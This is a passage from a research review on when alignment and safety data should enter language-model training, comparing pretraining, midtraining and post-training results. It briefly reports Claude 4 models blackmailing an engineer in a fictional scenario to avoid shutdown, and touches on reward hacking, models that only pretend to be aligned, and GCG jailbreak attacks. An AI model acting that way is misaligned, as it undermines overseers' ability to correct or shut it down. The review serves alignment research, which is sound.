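Adding aligned documents made the post-trained models somewhat less capable. Across seven benchmarks, the baseline averaged 49%, the model with documents throughout 45%, and both late models 47%. Which models lost more depended on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the baseline scored 85%, the late models 83%, and the model with documents throughout 74%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the baseline scored 53%, the model with documents throughout 51%, and the late models 47%. Because the team could not afford repeated runs, it is unclear how many of these differences are due to chance.

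Tice and colleagues then tested benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless material that can accidentally weaken safety behaviour. They trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Misalignment generally stayed at its post-training level, whatever the models had read in pretraining. In an earlier draft, the team had reported that about 120 million tokens of similar training returned the less aligned models to their base-model rates of misalignment. The later, larger experiment did not reproduce this. That removes one argument for intervening before post-training, which is that post-training only hides what the base model would do.

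Alignment documents gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned its four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all became misaligned well beyond those topics, and no choice of pretraining data was consistently better than the others.

The paper lists other limits. The models chose between two written options, which doesn't show what they would do over a long task with tools, though models of 6.9 billion parameters can't manage such tasks anyway. Post-training included no reinforcement learning and no safety data aimed at the risks in the questions. The error bars reflect variation between prompt formats, so they don't show how much results would differ between training runs.

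The paper's appendix reports that OLMo-3 7B, an openly released model whose post-training recipe Tice and colleagues largely copied, scored 15.2% with instructions only, the same as the model with the final continuation. OLMo-2 7B scored 17.3%, and 7.7% with the HHH prompt, lower than any of the models with aligned documents on unfiltered data. Neither OLMo model was trained on Tice and colleagues' documents. So the experiments show that aligned documents improve one baseline, but a developer with better general training might gain less from them. The researchers list as an open question whether such documents still help models with much more post-training.

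Readers raised several of these problems when the team posted its draft for public comment. One suspected that the content of the documents mattered more than when they appeared in training. He proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents before post-training it, and gave about even odds that the benefit would last as well as it did in the draft's aligned model. The researchers replied that they wanted to make such comparisons, and gave two reasons for acting before post-training. Developers may want to keep the last steps of training for capabilities, which later fine-tuning often damages, and a model that starts post-training with good expectations may be less likely to settle into a persona that only pretends to be aligned. The final continuation in the finished paper is close to the experiment the reader proposed, and the small gap between 15.2% and 13.2% favours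 his guess.

The same reader thought much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions, given how poorly the fiction had done. The reply was that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave. That is plausible, but the stories also resembled the test less. Separating the two explanations would require documents that describe the behavior just as densely but are much less similar to the test.

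Another objection was to filtering out discussion of AI. A model that has never read about reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) may still discover it during reinforcement learning and, without context, draw worse conclusions about what kind of system it is. The researchers agreed that they would not recommend such filtering, adding that it would also leave models badly informed about AI risk when people may want their help with it.

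A more basic objection was that the method might hide the early signs of misalignment without removing the cause. According to this argument, a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, whether or not it has read stories about machines that do so, and the danger would appear only once it had a real opportunity to gain power. Testing small models with multiple-choice questions cannot settle this. The objection applies equally to early and late documents, so it casts doubt on the method more than on the timing.

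### Does later data displace earlier learning?

Late documents could work by overwriting what a model learned earlier, or by adding something that takes precedence when the model answers. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, observed the second process in a model of 11.5 million parameters. After "Sue cried because", a model that has learned the link between names and pronouns should continue with "she", even though "he" is more common in web text. Their model got 94% of such cases right by step 925 of a 4,400-step run. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, though the data mixture had not changed and still contained evidence for the rule. It still answered correctly after "Tom cried because", where the rule and the general preference for "he" agree.

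To follow the competition inside the model, they computed a margin over a set $\mathcal P$ of prompts with female names:

$$\text{CM}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal P}\big[\log p_\theta(\textit{she}\mid x)-\log p_\theta(\textit{he}\mid x)\big].$$

A positive margin means the rule is stronger than the general preference for "he". In the two web-text runs where the measure was reliable, the margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in behaviour. The model had kept the sentence pattern, but the preference for "he" had displaced the rule.

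Whether the rule survived depended on how often the training text supported it. It lasted in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories where "she" often follows a girl's name, and in none of the runs on web text. Li and Sreedhar then edited the stories. Changing every supporting "she" to "he" destroyed the rule in all three runs, but changing only enough to balance the evidence did not. Adding support to the web text did not restore the rule, even at three times the density in TinyStories.

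For alignment, this suggests that what a model learns early needs continued support from later data. The rest of the corpus might override aligned documents that appear only at the start of pretraining, just as it overrode the pronoun rule, which favours putting at least some of them late. The failure to restore the rule counts somewhat against the late view, because it suggests that adding good examples does not always correct what a model has already learned. However, Li and Sreedhar changed the composition of whole corpora and did not vary when the examples arrived.

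Model size also matters, at least for the pronoun rule. Li and Sreedhar tested public checkpoints of OLMo-1B and of Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All of them learned the rule early, and only the smaller ones later lost it. Among the Pythia models, the collapse was deepest in the smallest and had disappeared by 410 million parameters.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the reverse problem, in which early data makes later data harder to learn. They compare a model that begins on the target data with one that begins on something else, after both have gone through the same second phase. For a model with $N$ parameters and target loss $\ell$, the lasting damage is

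$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{ood}}(t)\big)-\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{tgt}}(t)\big)\Big],$$

where "ood" marks the model that began on other data and "tgt" the one that began on the target. In practice, they trained until performance on the target levelled off. In simple image networks that began on randomly labelled pictures, the damage was large for narrow networks and nearly zero for wide ones. The wide networks also reused fewer of the same neurons in the second phase, which suggests that they learned the new task with spare capacity and had less need to repurpose what they had.

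Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. In the first half of training, each model read either English or one of four alternatives (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, they all read mostly English. At all three sizes, the models that began on something else finished with higher English loss. The amount of data grew with the model, so the largest models had no more spare capacity relative to their task. This result may count against late data, but the models that began on English also read far more English in total, which could explain their lower loss. Harwani and Zheng say that each half was largely long enough for learning to converge, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

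Their remedy was to replace 30% of training updates with examples from a tenth of the later English data, starting in the first half. At one billion parameters, this lowered the final English loss with every alternative they tried. A developer could likewise mix in a sample of alignment documents early and leave the rest for midtraining, although these experiments measured loss and not behaviour.

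Harwani and Zheng also cite work by Huang and colleagues (2026) showing that greater capacity helps models resist the overwriting of useful features. If larger models do retain more, expectations about AI from early pretraining might be harder to dislodge with late documents. But less might need to be dislodged if a large model can learn the new material alongside the old, and the new material could then survive post-training better. The pronoun and English experiments don't show which of these effects would dominate in a frontier model's choices.

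### Where laboratories put their alignment data

Accounts from developers in 2026 mostly describe adding alignment documents after the bulk of pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put training on documents about Claude's constitution before training on conversations that demonstrate good answers and before reinforcement learning. They developed the document training while studying why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had covered ordinary chat but not tasks where the model uses tools, and that outside the covered cases the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

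To change those expectations, the team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution. Misalignment in blackmail scenarios fell significantly, although none of the stories was written specifically about blackmail. A larger collection of constitution documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This tests generalisation better than Tice and colleagues' questions do, because the documents were much less similar to the evaluation. Fiction had worked poorly in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The difference may be that Anthropic's models are more capable or that its stories contain more relevant detail.

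Data introduced even later also worked. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the assistant refuses to act unethically in scenarios like those in the test. Plain refusals reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, but about 85 million tokens of responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 1%. The team then matched that result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant advises them. In these experiments, the quality of the reasoning mattered more than the quantity of data, and large changes were still possible after pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

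People disagree about what to call this stage. In the comments on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, one commenter objected that nothing in Anthropic's account shows a change to pretraining, and the post's author conceded that "Alignment Midtrained" might be more accurate. Another commenter noted that the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's test targeted harmlessness. Training for helpfulness or raw capability might erode the gains more, especially if the model had resorted to blackmail to be helpful.

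Li and colleagues, also working with Anthropic, provide some evidence that their specification documents shape what the model learns from later fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* trained Google's Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. The paper calls this midtraining, though the starting checkpoint had already been through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI has run its own late-stage test of Tice and colleagues' hypothesis.

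These choices show that laboratories find late insertion practical, but a developer may choose it because experiments are cheaper at that stage, without having compared it with earlier insertion. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on durability as mixed in its review of related work. Some teams found that the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning, while others saw them fade during training for reasoning or weaken when the model had to resist active pressure.

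## The case that the best time depends on the goal

The evidence for the late view comes mostly from studies of documents about AI behaviour, while the early view relies mostly on studies of basic features. Sam and colleagues studied more ordinary safety data, such as refusals of harmful requests, and found no single best time to introduce it. The safest time to start depended on how the finished model generated text and on what the researchers did to the model afterwards.

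### The safety data and the warning tag

The data were the rewritten passages, refusal dialogues and warning tag from Maini and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote passages with harmfulness scores from 1 to 3 out of 5, using twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. The team also turned the refusal dialogues into articles on the ethics of each case, which they call moral education.

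The warning tag made up 5% of the length of harmful passages and never appeared in safe text. The team also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% led to the fewest harmful answers.

SafeBeam, the search that uses the tag to avoid harmful continuations, extends each partial answer with several possible next tokens. It discards the half of these candidates most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. It discards half the candidates at every step, whether they are all harmless or all harmful, so the search can be no safer than the safest candidates the model generates.

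To see what each ingredient contributed, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Each row after the second adds one ingredient to the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
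| + rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + warning tag | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model more compliant with harmful requests than training on raw text. The researchers argue that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material if its training data contains none. Average scores on standard benchmarks were almost the same, at 42.8% for raw text and 42.9% with everything except the tag.

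Maini and colleagues also compared introducing the tag in pretraining with introducing it only in instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning). After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model with the tag in its pretraining data complied with about 8% of harmful requests, while the model trained on the tag only in instruction tuning complied with about 30%. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining.

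The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tag's timing. The paper describes the second model as having had standard pretraining, a phrase it otherwise uses for raw web text. If it means the same here, that model also lacked the rewritten passages, refusals and moral education, which would account for most of the 22-point gap. The tag in pretraining lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 12 points, from 20.0% to 8.4%, and the tag in instruction tuning lowered it by about 9, from 38.8% to 30%. The early tag still had a much larger proportional effect, removing more than half of the remaining harmful answers, compared with about a quarter for the late tag. But the early model also saw tagged examples again during instruction tuning, so the test compared exposure at both stages with exposure at the later stage alone.

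### Four schedules for the same data

Sam and colleagues varied when safety data entered pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web text, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They added this data to the safe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and never added it in the control. They ran one series with all the interventions and another without the tag. Each run used 32 H100 GPUs for six to seven days.

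All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals and other safety examples, and finally one pass through GSM8K. The researchers measured attack success after each of the three stages. For the base models, they used the openings of harmful texts as prompts.

They generated answers with ordinary sampling, which draws each token at random from the ten most probable, and with SafeBeam, using ten beams. In a separate test, they attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string to append to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success.

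| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | no noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the control was the least safe base model, so safety data still improved safety when it arrived after 360 billion tokens of other text. This counts against any version of early commitment in which the first half of training fixes how a model responds to harmful requests. The 0% schedule copies Maini and colleagues' recipe, and the control copies their model trained on the safest text, so the rates of 20.0% and 43.8% in the earlier table show roughly how far apart the two would be after training on GSM8K.

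None of the schedules tests late insertion as laboratories practise it. Starting the safety data 60% of the way through the run leaves 40% of training, or 240 billion tokens, whereas midtraining in Tice and colleagues' experiments took up only the last 9% of their training run.

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests too. In a test on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, models that started safety training earlier complied slightly more often with ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful when they complied.

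The team also examined the models' activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of those activations to tell safe text from harmful text. They trained each probe on 500 safe and 500 harmful examples. Earlier starts made the two kinds of text easier to separate. The effect was slight without the tag and larger with it, and separation was best with the tag and a start at 0%.

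### The January and February versions

The abstract of the paper's January 2026 version states that "introducing interventions earlier generally yields more robust models". The February abstract states instead that the best time varies. The February wording is a better summary even of the January text, which already reports that starting interventions at 20% or 60% gave the safest base models under ordinary sampling.

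The simpler lesson in the January text depends partly on an inconsistent use of "early". In the introduction, Sam and colleagues count starts at 20% and 60% as early and report that these resist GCG better than a start at 0%. In the conclusion, their examples of earlier starts are 0% and 20%. For ordinary sampling after GSM8K, they name about 20% as the best start in the results, 0% or 20% in a figure caption, and 20% or 60% in the summary that follows, so only 20% appears in all three places. The abstract also reports no increase in refusals of harmless requests, which is true of ordinary sampling but not of SafeBeam.

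The February version adds an evaluation on seven capability benchmarks and moves the chart of SafeBeam's refusals to the appendix. In January, the researchers conceded the objection that models with earlier starts had seen more safety tokens. In February, they reply that safety does not rise steadily with the number of those tokens. The reply works for ordinary sampling, where the model with the most safety data was not the safest, but not for SafeBeam, where that model usually was the safest.

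### How well the explanations fit

For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from training on general text before any safety data, and that its safe behaviour then survives fine-tuning better. Their results after fine-tuning don't fit this well. A start at 60% allows the most general text beforehand, but the best start after GSM8K was about 20%. Some other effect would have to favour earlier starts, perhaps because a later start leaves room for less safety data.

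The results with SafeBeam also count against the suggestion. If safety data in the first 120 billion tokens hampered a model's grasp of language, the harm should appear however the model generates text. But with SafeBeam, models trained on safety data from the start (0%) were the safest at all three stages and gave the most helpful answers to harmless requests.

They explain the SafeBeam result by suggesting that a model trained with the tag from the start learns better which text the tag goes with. The probe results support this, but under GCG attack, SafeBeam worked best in models that first saw the tag at 20% or 60%, which the researchers call surprising. One possible explanation is that GCG, which tailors its string to each model, finds strings that make a harmful answer likely and the tag unlikely. The experiments don't test this.

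The probes also show that a model can recognise harmful text without being less likely to write it. Models that started at 0% separated harmful text from other text most cleanly, but they were still not the safest under ordinary sampling. SafeBeam uses this recognition by discarding answers when the tag becomes likely, a step that ordinary sampling lacks. This suggests that data meant to build a detector inside the model should come from the start, while data meant to change what the model writes by default can wait a little.

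That version depends on differences that may not all be real. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from five rounds of sampling, and SafeBeam always gives the same output, so neither shows how much a second pretraining run would differ. The gap between the control and the other models agrees with Maini and colleagues' results, but the ranking of 20% against 60% has no such support.

### Why exposure to toxic text can help

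The poor showing of models trained only on safe text needs an explanation of its own. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose that such a model lacks a distinct internal representation of toxicity for later correction to act on. A network usually has more features to represent than dimensions to represent them in, so features have to share directions in the space of its activations. If $v_i$ is a vector of length one that points in the direction of feature $i$, the feature's entanglement is

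$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

At zero, one can change the feature without disturbing any other. At one, its direction coincides with another feature's or is the exact opposite. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, where $N>M$, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

The researchers first trained a toy transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which this limit is 0.43. They made some features rare in the training data, and these were more entangled than the rest. As they added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

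Li and colleagues then pretrained OLMo-1B on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, mixed with posts from the forum 4chan. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Probes on the attention heads recognised toxic statements only about one percentage point more accurately on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. The number of accurate heads matters for steering, which shifts the activations of selected heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

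The next table gives the toxicity of the models' output on prompts from the Toxigen benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

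The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic but made every correction more effective. The benefit was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for preference optimisation and steering. With more than 10% 4chan text, the toxicity of steered models rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Conditional training, which labels each pretraining text as toxic or not, reached 19.0 at best.

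Strong steering damaged the models' general ability. It raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model with 10% 4chan text, and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model. Weak steering of the 4chan model seems the better tradeoff, since it produced less toxic text than strong steering of the clean model and raised the loss only to 2.65. On a second benchmark, however, strong steering of the clean model gave the less toxic output (13.3 against 20.1).

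Without steering, GCG attacks using 200 harmful prompts succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. Exposure to toxic text therefore gave no protection by itself. Like the tag, it made the model easier to control, which helps only if someone then uses that control.

Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text, not its timing, but their explanation implies that a model has to be exposed to harmful material before correction can target it. This fits an odd result from Tice and colleagues, whose models became less misaligned after post-training if they had been trained on text about misaligned AI throughout training. It also suggests another way to interpret Sam and colleagues' schedules with the tag. The tagged harmful text was introduced together with the rewritten passages and refusals, so a later start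 delayed both the model's first exposure to harmful text and its first training in how to handle it.

### Learning one thing before another

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, varied the order of training data in transformers small enough to analyze in detail. In their first task, a two-layer network reads four five-symbol strings, each followed by either its first or its last symbol, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a fifth string. Some networks trained on an even mixture of the two rules throughout, while others began with 90% "copy last" and moved gradually to an even mixture. All 100 networks on the gradual schedule learned to apply both rules to new strings, but only 22 of the 100 on the even mixture did.

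The team then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one rule and keep following the other. Networks trained on the even mixture also began to refuse the rule they were supposed to keep following, although they recovered as fine-tuning went on. Networks trained on the gradual schedule rarely made this mistake.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, which removes the part that depends on the input. In networks trained on the even mixture, accuracy fell to 51.9% on "copy first" and 42.9% on "copy last", so both rules depended on that layer. In the other networks, accuracy on "copy first" fell to 2.1% while "copy last" stayed at 99.1%. Fine-tuning could suppress one rule without disturbing the other in those networks because different parts of the network carried them out.

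A schedule that changes over time may not be necessary, since five networks trained on a constant mixture of 85% and 15% also learned both rules and refused selectively. As with the gradual schedule, these networks learned one rule well before the other. The link between separate circuits and selective refusal was much weaker in four-layer networks (a correlation of −0.21) than in two-layer ones (−0.70), so it is risky to extend the result to models with dozens of layers.

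The second task is closer to alignment. Four-layer networks learned to write short descriptions of people, subject to rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining on one schedule and stayed at 40% on another, with the same total number of rule-breaking sentences. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on sentences that broke no rules. Afterwards, networks from both schedules wrote almost no rule-breaking sentences of their own. But when given prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, networks from the rising schedule were less likely to break it than networks from the constant one.

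The team also ran the rising schedule backwards, from 80% rule-breaking text down to 5%. At the end of pretraining, when they had just trained on mostly clean text, these networks broke the rules less often than those on the rising schedule. After fine-tuning, they broke the rules more often than the rising-schedule networks, and about as often as networks that had trained on 80% rule-breaking text throughout. Both schedules contained the same amount of bad text, so the amount can't explain the difference. Recency can't explain it either, because the networks that had seen the most bad text just before fine-tuning broke the rules less often afterward.

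In this small setting, neither later clean data nor fine-tuning removed the effect of early data. But the setting is far from a language model's pretraining, since the networks had five rules to learn and went through a pool of 1,200 sentences hundreds of times. Keeping rule-breaking text at a constant 5% also worked as well as the rising schedule, which held that text back early on.

Bruijns and colleagues' results and Sam and colleagues' results for ordinary sampling both favour a clean start, but the two studies differ on what leads a model to separate good from bad internally. In the copying task, networks that learned the two rules one after the other distinguished them internally, while networks trained on an even mixture from the start barely did. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the cleanest separation came from mixing harmful and safe text from the first token. Labels may explain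 the difference, since the tag marks harmful text but nothing in the copying task indicates which rule applies. Neither team tested this, but if it is right, developers gain most from holding back harmful text when it is unlabelled.

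## Whether a fixed basin means fixed behaviour

Even if early training fixes the basin in which a language model ends up, developers face a deadline for adding alignment data only if the basin also determines the model's behaviour and later data cannot move the model out of it. The best evidence that a model's basin is related to its behaviour comes from small text classifiers.

### Basins with different strategies

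In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in QQP, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is acceptable English. All the copies for a task started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and, for MNLI and QQP, in the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

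Each task also has a diagnostic set of examples unlike those in training. For MNLI, the researchers used sentence pairs that can mislead a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that ignores word order may answer that it does.

To sort the models into groups, Juneja and colleagues used a stricter relative of the loss barrier $B$. Their convexity gap is the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between two models:

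$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\sup_{\gamma,\beta\in[0,1]}B\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\;\beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big).$$

Blended models often have a lower loss than either end, so a ridge in the middle of the line may not rise above the ends. The convexity gap includes such ridges, which the ordinary barrier leaves out. A clustering algorithm then divided the models for each task into two groups, with small gaps within each group and larger gaps between the two.

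The table gives each group's average scores, multiplied by 100. The measures are accuracy for MNLI, F1 (which penalizes both missed and false matches) for QQP, and the Matthews correlation (on which guessing scores zero) for CoLA.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test, larger group | Ordinary test, smaller group | Diagnostic test, larger group | Diagnostic test, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
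| MNLI | 100 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | 100 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | 48 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The result is clearest on MNLI. The two groups are almost equally accurate on ordinary examples, but models in the larger group get three times as many trick examples right. The 12 models in the smaller group behave as if word order didn't matter. The larger group still fails most trick examples, but its typical mistakes require some grasp of grammar, such as assuming that a sentence implies any clause it contains.

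The other two tasks support the link less well. On QQP, the groups differ by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic set. The gap on the ordinary test is about three times as large as the diagnostic gap when each is measured relative to the spread within the larger group, so one group may simply contain better models. On CoLA, the smaller group contains only one model.

Juneja and colleagues also followed the QQP models through fine-tuning. Some models near the border drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. They conclude that basins trap models, and that one could predict a model's final strategy early in fine-tuning. This result fits the early view, because the models looked alike on ordinary data, differed in unusual cases, and did not converge with more training of the same kind.

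However, the models settled into these basins during fine-tuning. Copies of the same fully pretrained BERT ended up in both MNLI groups, and a different data order and initial classification layer were enough to change which group a copy joined. If the result carried over to assistants, the start of post-training would be important, and the start of pretraining less so.

The clear groups also disappeared when the team repeated the MNLI test with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. The barriers between RoBERTa models were about as high as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models did better on the trick examples. A barrier between two models is therefore not a reliable sign that they follow different strategies. Even for BERT, the convexity gap predicted performance on the trick examples much better than the ordinary barrier did. The distance between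 weights also separated the groups clearly, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that it may matter more than the barriers.

### Similar outputs from different basins

If basins determined behaviour, models in different basins should keep behaving differently. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far this is true of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of five sizes, they compared five runs with different initial weights and different data orders. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a context $c$ and two models that assign probabilities $p(s\mid c)$ and $q(s\mid c)$ to each possible next token $s$, it is

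$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s\mid c)\,\log\frac{p(s\mid c)}{q(s\mid c)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and over contexts from 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models give all tokens nearly equal probability, so they agree trivially.
2. From step 16 to about step 256, they learn how common each token is and mostly ignore context. Their predictions become much more alike.
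3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they begin to use context, each in its own way. Their predictions move apart, although every model keeps getting better at predicting text.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest barely do so at all and end about as far apart as they began.

Step 2,000 is only 1.4% of the way through a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, but the third phase isn't necessarily when each model commits to a basin. Unlike the copies in a sibling test, these runs share no part of their training, so they could have been in different basins from the start. The third phase also ends at about the time the learning rate finishes its warm-up, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that warm-up may have affected the early phases.

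Other evidence suggests that such runs usually end in different basins. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), researchers retrained transformers from new random weights on three large text datasets and found no linear connectivity between the results, even after trying many reorderings of the attention heads. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports that blends of two separately pretrained models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-C4, failed at basic language modelling.

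*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) reports an average barrier of 4.93 between 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different seeds, compared with a loss of about 3.2 for the models themselves. Yet their internal representations of text were very similar, with each layer scoring between 0.88 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling. Speck and Shepard conclude that the models compute nearly the same function with differently arranged weights.

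The slow reconvergence in Pythia therefore probably happens between models in different basins. This weakens the claim that the basin determines behaviour, because training on the same kind of text makes the models' predictions more alike wherever they are in weight space. But it is not evidence against early commitment in the geometric sense, since the models' predictions can converge while each model stays in its own basin.

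The models' predictions ended up similar for frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but much less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For infrequent tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. This matters for alignment because two models with almost the same average predictions could still respond differently to a dilemma about shutting down an AI, if such a dilemma is more like a rare context than a common one.

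A larger study of the same model family found a similar split between averages and individual answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to five existing ones, for ten seeds at each of the five sizes. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, apart from two of the 410-million-parameter runs, which suffered sudden spikes in loss. To see whether models of the same size also gave the same answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

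$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

On two sets of science questions, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If four options are chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions, so they could have similar leaderboard scores and still disagree on more than a third.

This disagreement cannot be attributed to early training, because the seeds changed the order of the data throughout training. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run's earlier answers with its final ones. The kappa for this comparison was about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000 and then rose until the end, so many answers were still changing long after the first few per cent of training. Many of these questions are hard for small models, and a slight change in the weights may flip an answer that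 was close to a guess.

The team then tried to predict final accuracy from statistics of the weights. The two failing runs looked abnormal well before their scores dropped, but a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. This suggests that the early weights, at least as summarised by these statistics, do not determine a model's final accuracy.

### Reordered data and changed data

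The sibling test only changes the order of the data, so it doesn't show that later data cannot move a model out of its basin. A model that stays in its basin when the data is reordered may still leave it when the data itself changes.

The gradients show why. Let $L_P$ be the average loss on ordinary text. At any given weights, the gradient of $L_P$ is the same for both siblings, and shuffling only adds noise that tends to cancel out over many batches. Now suppose that one copy trains on a mixture in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the text is alignment documents, with average loss $L_Q$. Its expected gradient is

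$$\nabla L_P+\lambda\,(\nabla L_Q-\nabla L_P).$$

The second term keeps pushing the weights in a direction that favours the new documents until the model has learned what it can from them. Even where the gradient on ordinary text is zero ($\nabla L_P=0$), the new documents still contribute $\lambda\nabla L_Q$. The mixture also has its own loss surface, and a ridge that separates two solutions on ordinary text may be lower or absent on that surface.

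Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found that ResNets can be stable when the training data is reordered but unstable when its mixture changes. They made two copies of an image network with the same initial weights and trained each copy on a different half of the data. When the halves had the same balance of classes, they found settings at which the ResNets stayed linearly connected, even with different shuffles. When they instead gave one copy 20% of the examples from the first five classes and 80% from the other five, and gave the other copy the rest, there was a barrier between the ResNets.

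Among the other networks, copies of simple fully connected networks and of an 11-layer VGG (an older image network) stayed connected despite the imbalance, but copies of deeper VGGs did not. With small batches, copies of most of the deeper networks separated even when the two halves of the data were balanced and the classes came in the same order. Larger batches or lower learning rates reduced the barriers. Because the copies had different data from the first step, the experiment does not show whether a network that has already settled would leave its basin when the mixture changes, as it does in midtraining.

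Speck and Shepard trained GPT-2 on about 2.5 billion tokens. At step 200 of 9,536, just as the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in a single batch with a sequence containing a 194-token passage. The altered run and its unaltered twin had identical weights until then, and both trained on the same data afterwards. The researchers did this with eight seeds and three passages: one about a real person, one about an invented person and one of random characters.

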